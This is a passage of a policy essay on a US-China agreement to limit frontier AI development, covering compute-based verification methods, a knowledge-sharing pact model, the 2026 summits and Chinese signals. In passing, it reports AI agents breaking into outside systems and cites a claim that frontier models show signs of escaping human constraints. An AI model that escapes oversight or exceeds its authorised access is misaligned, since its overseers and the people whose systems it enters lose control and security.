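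The main obstacle is US opposition. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed any form of globalist regulation of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI, and would not let it happen. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he also called for care with what he described as a few bad elements in an almost entirely good technology. The United States has most of the frontier companies, so without it, other democracies could agree on standards but could do little about the speed of development.

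### How inspectors could check a limit

An agreement with China would need far better verification, since neither government would accept the other's word. Compute is the most practical thing to limit because the chips come from a handful of factories, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and power. Algorithms are harder to limit because they can be carried on a memory stick.

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California law. An H100 chip in ordinary use performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need about a month to complete such a run. The chips would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. With 10,000 chips, the run would take more than nine months. Anyone breaking the ban would therefore have to hide either a very large site or a smaller one for a long time.

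Inspectors would start with a register of chips, built from the factories' sales records. They could then visit data centres and check chips at random. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing or breaking the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Inspectors could also time a chip's reply to a coded message to help verify its location. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. Amodei supports an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but the same method would work for arms control inspectors.

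The harder task is to find out what the chips are doing without learning the other country's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of its training runs. The inspector picks a snapshot, repeats a short piece of the recorded training and checks that the result matches the snapshot. If a developer has left a large run out of its records, some snapshots will not match any recorded run.

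*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Using several at once makes cheating harder, because a cheater would have to defeat them all. But nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, so a government that wanted a treaty in early 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspectors, satellites and spies.

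Some developments would remain very hard to detect. Better algorithms leave no trace that a satellite could photograph, and a stolen model needs no training run. The activity that worries Amodei most, AI agents doing AI research, looks much like AI agents doing anything else. Inspectors could recognise pre-training from its network traffic, because it needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognise because it looks from the outside much like serving customers. A limit on the size of training runs is therefore easier to verify than a waiting period.

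### How much a hidden project could achieve

Verification only has to catch a secret project before it overtakes the companies that obey the agreement. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed, the United States has a seven-month lead, and China secretly uses a quarter of its compute for frontier research. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The secret project would then work at half speed, no faster than the American companies, so it would not close the gap.

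| Share of China's compute in the secret project | Speed | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | never |
| 50% | 71% | 34 |
| 75% | 87% | 19 |
| 100% | 100% | 14 |

If inspectors could rule out a hidden stock of more than about a quarter of China's chips, the United States would risk little by keeping to an agreement. They can't do that today, because if the number of smuggled chips is at the top of Epoch AI's range, the usual estimates miss about a third of China's compute. Even so, a project that used all of this missing compute would need most of a decade to catch up, which gives inspectors plenty of time.

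The calculation is too reassuring in two respects. It assumes that the hidden project makes steady progress, when it might discover a much better method or steal an American model's weights. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which would widen a small advantage in speed. An agreement would be safest if the countries made it before AI could do most AI research, and if American companies had secured their models by then.

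### Paying a laggard to hold back

China would need a reason to accept an agreement that leaves it in second place. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader can share knowledge to persuade a laggard to drop out of a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it to build bombs.

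In the model, two countries can fund research in each period. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both countries. Ordinary discoveries benefit a country that has them, and benefit it more if the other country doesn't. Any discovery may also turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period.

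Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either country breaks the pact, both race from then on. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to win and suffers fewer accidents. The laggard loses its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of free, tested technology.

Whether the pact holds depends on the value of everyday AI discoveries and on how far the laggard is behind. If everyday discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will not do research, with or without a pact. If they are worth more, a laggard would always do research without a pact, and the pact may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

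In one example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The winner gains 1 per period and the other country loses 4. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is two discoveries, both countries keep the pact. When it is three or more, the leader stops sharing, because the laggard no longer threatens it. If the loss is only 1, the leader won't share whatever the gap. Higher stakes can therefore help, because they make the leader more afraid of a race. But if everyday AI is valuable enough, both countries race however far apart they are.

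Paying a laggard to stop its research often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. For the same reason, the pact can survive some secrecy. If transformative AI is far off, secret research isn't worth the expense to the laggard and the risk of an accident that would expose it.

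The best historical parallel is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The superpowers then added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, alliances also explain part of that restraint, and some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb.

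This bargain currently suits the United States and China poorly. Chinese companies already get much of the leader's knowledge through distillation, without promising anything in return. The new American defences against distillation could change that by giving Washington something to trade, but Washington doesn't want to trade it. Amodei's plan combines talks with strict export controls. According to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said that they were not part of the September talks. The pact would also require the laggard to give up transformative AI for good, a greater humiliation than the one that contributed to Japan's decision to abandon the naval treaty.

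### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about the risks of AI but have not agreed on any limits to its development. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think such talks serve the United States even if they produce no treaty, because they offer insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

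In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent later said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

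When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent announced the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count. Two days before the meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

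Steps like a warning channel are still useful. A government that sees an AI agent attacking its networks could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate before retaliating, and the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 show how easily that question could arise. But a warning channel doesn't slow anyone's AI development, and a president could set one up while still believing that whoever wins the AI race will win overall.

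Trump seems to believe this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the September summit he refused to slow AI development and claimed an American lead of a year or more. If he is right about the lead, Amodei's rule would allow a longer slowdown than it would under the usual estimate of a seven-month lead. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has not offered to slow Chinese development either.

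### What China says and whether it is racing

Chinese statements on AI risk carry different weight depending on who makes them. Xi's words are official policy, though very general. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. This announcement is also official, but it is a statement of intent, not a law, and sets no limit on capability or compute.

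That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Because the Party controls the journal, the essay shows that such fears are respectable in Beijing, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. A country that is behind also has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down, and would publish the same warnings whether or not it believed them.

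In September, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, quoted experts who saw the American debate as a plan to contain China. They were giving their own views. Their suspicion is compatible with *Qiushi*'s alarm, because a Chinese official could think both that superintelligence is dangerous and that Americans are using the danger as a pretext.

Beijing's aims are easier to judge from what it buys and builds than from what it publishes. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip it could get. Nvidia's H200 is the best processor Chinese buyers can get with an American licence, and Bessent says they have ordered very few because China is trying to build its own chip industry. This suggests that Beijing ranks independence in chips above speed at the frontier. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also sets targets for how widely the economy uses AI,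 but none for reaching superintelligence.

This supports Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China is not obviously racing, but it leaves room for doubt. Chinese companies are short of chips and plainly want to catch up, and the government could change course quickly if it decided that the frontier mattered most. The evidence is good enough to make approaching Beijing worthwhile, but inspections would still be necessary.

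### The case against an agreement, and the replies

Sceptics fear secret projects most, and the Soviet biological weapons programme gives them a strong precedent. A large AI project is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. The danger would grow as China makes more of its own chips, since inspectors could no longer rely on the sales records of foreign factories. A treaty would then have to give inspectors access to Chinese chip plants too.

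Nuclear arms control may also have been easier for a reason unrelated to inspection. Stafford and Trager point out that once two countries can destroy each other, an extra warhead adds little, so neither gained much by secretly keeping some. In AI, a slight lead at the right moment might matter a great deal. The United States and China would therefore need to trust each other more than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and they have little trust now. One answer is to rely on the ability to react. If the American government discovered a violation, it could return to full speed at once, with about ten times as much compute as China, and China would know this in advance. Short agreements that both sides must renew would also limit what either could lose.

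Other countries could catch up while the two leaders held back. This would take a long time, because by Epoch AI's figures the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, and American companies own part of the rest. The United States and its allies could also refuse to sell chips to a country that stayed outside the agreement. Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because once a company has published one near the frontier, anybody with enough chips can improve it, and no treaty can undo the release. A lasting agreement would probably have to restrict the release of such models, which would be a significant concession for China because its companies publish so many.

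Some people think the United States needn't wait for an international agreement. Parrack argues that it has room to pace the frontier without one, and Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it, a question that the rivalry with China has let Amodei avoid. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. If every country paused, his fear of authoritarian states would no longer be a reason to object, but he would still have his other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

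A limited slowdown could also test whether China would reciprocate. If American companies worked at half speed for three months while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose at most six weeks of its lead. It would learn something about Chinese intentions that intelligence estimates can't supply, and could then speed up again. The test would work only if China knew what the United States was offering and the United States could see how China responded, so even a limited slowdown would need some of the inspections that a treaty requires.
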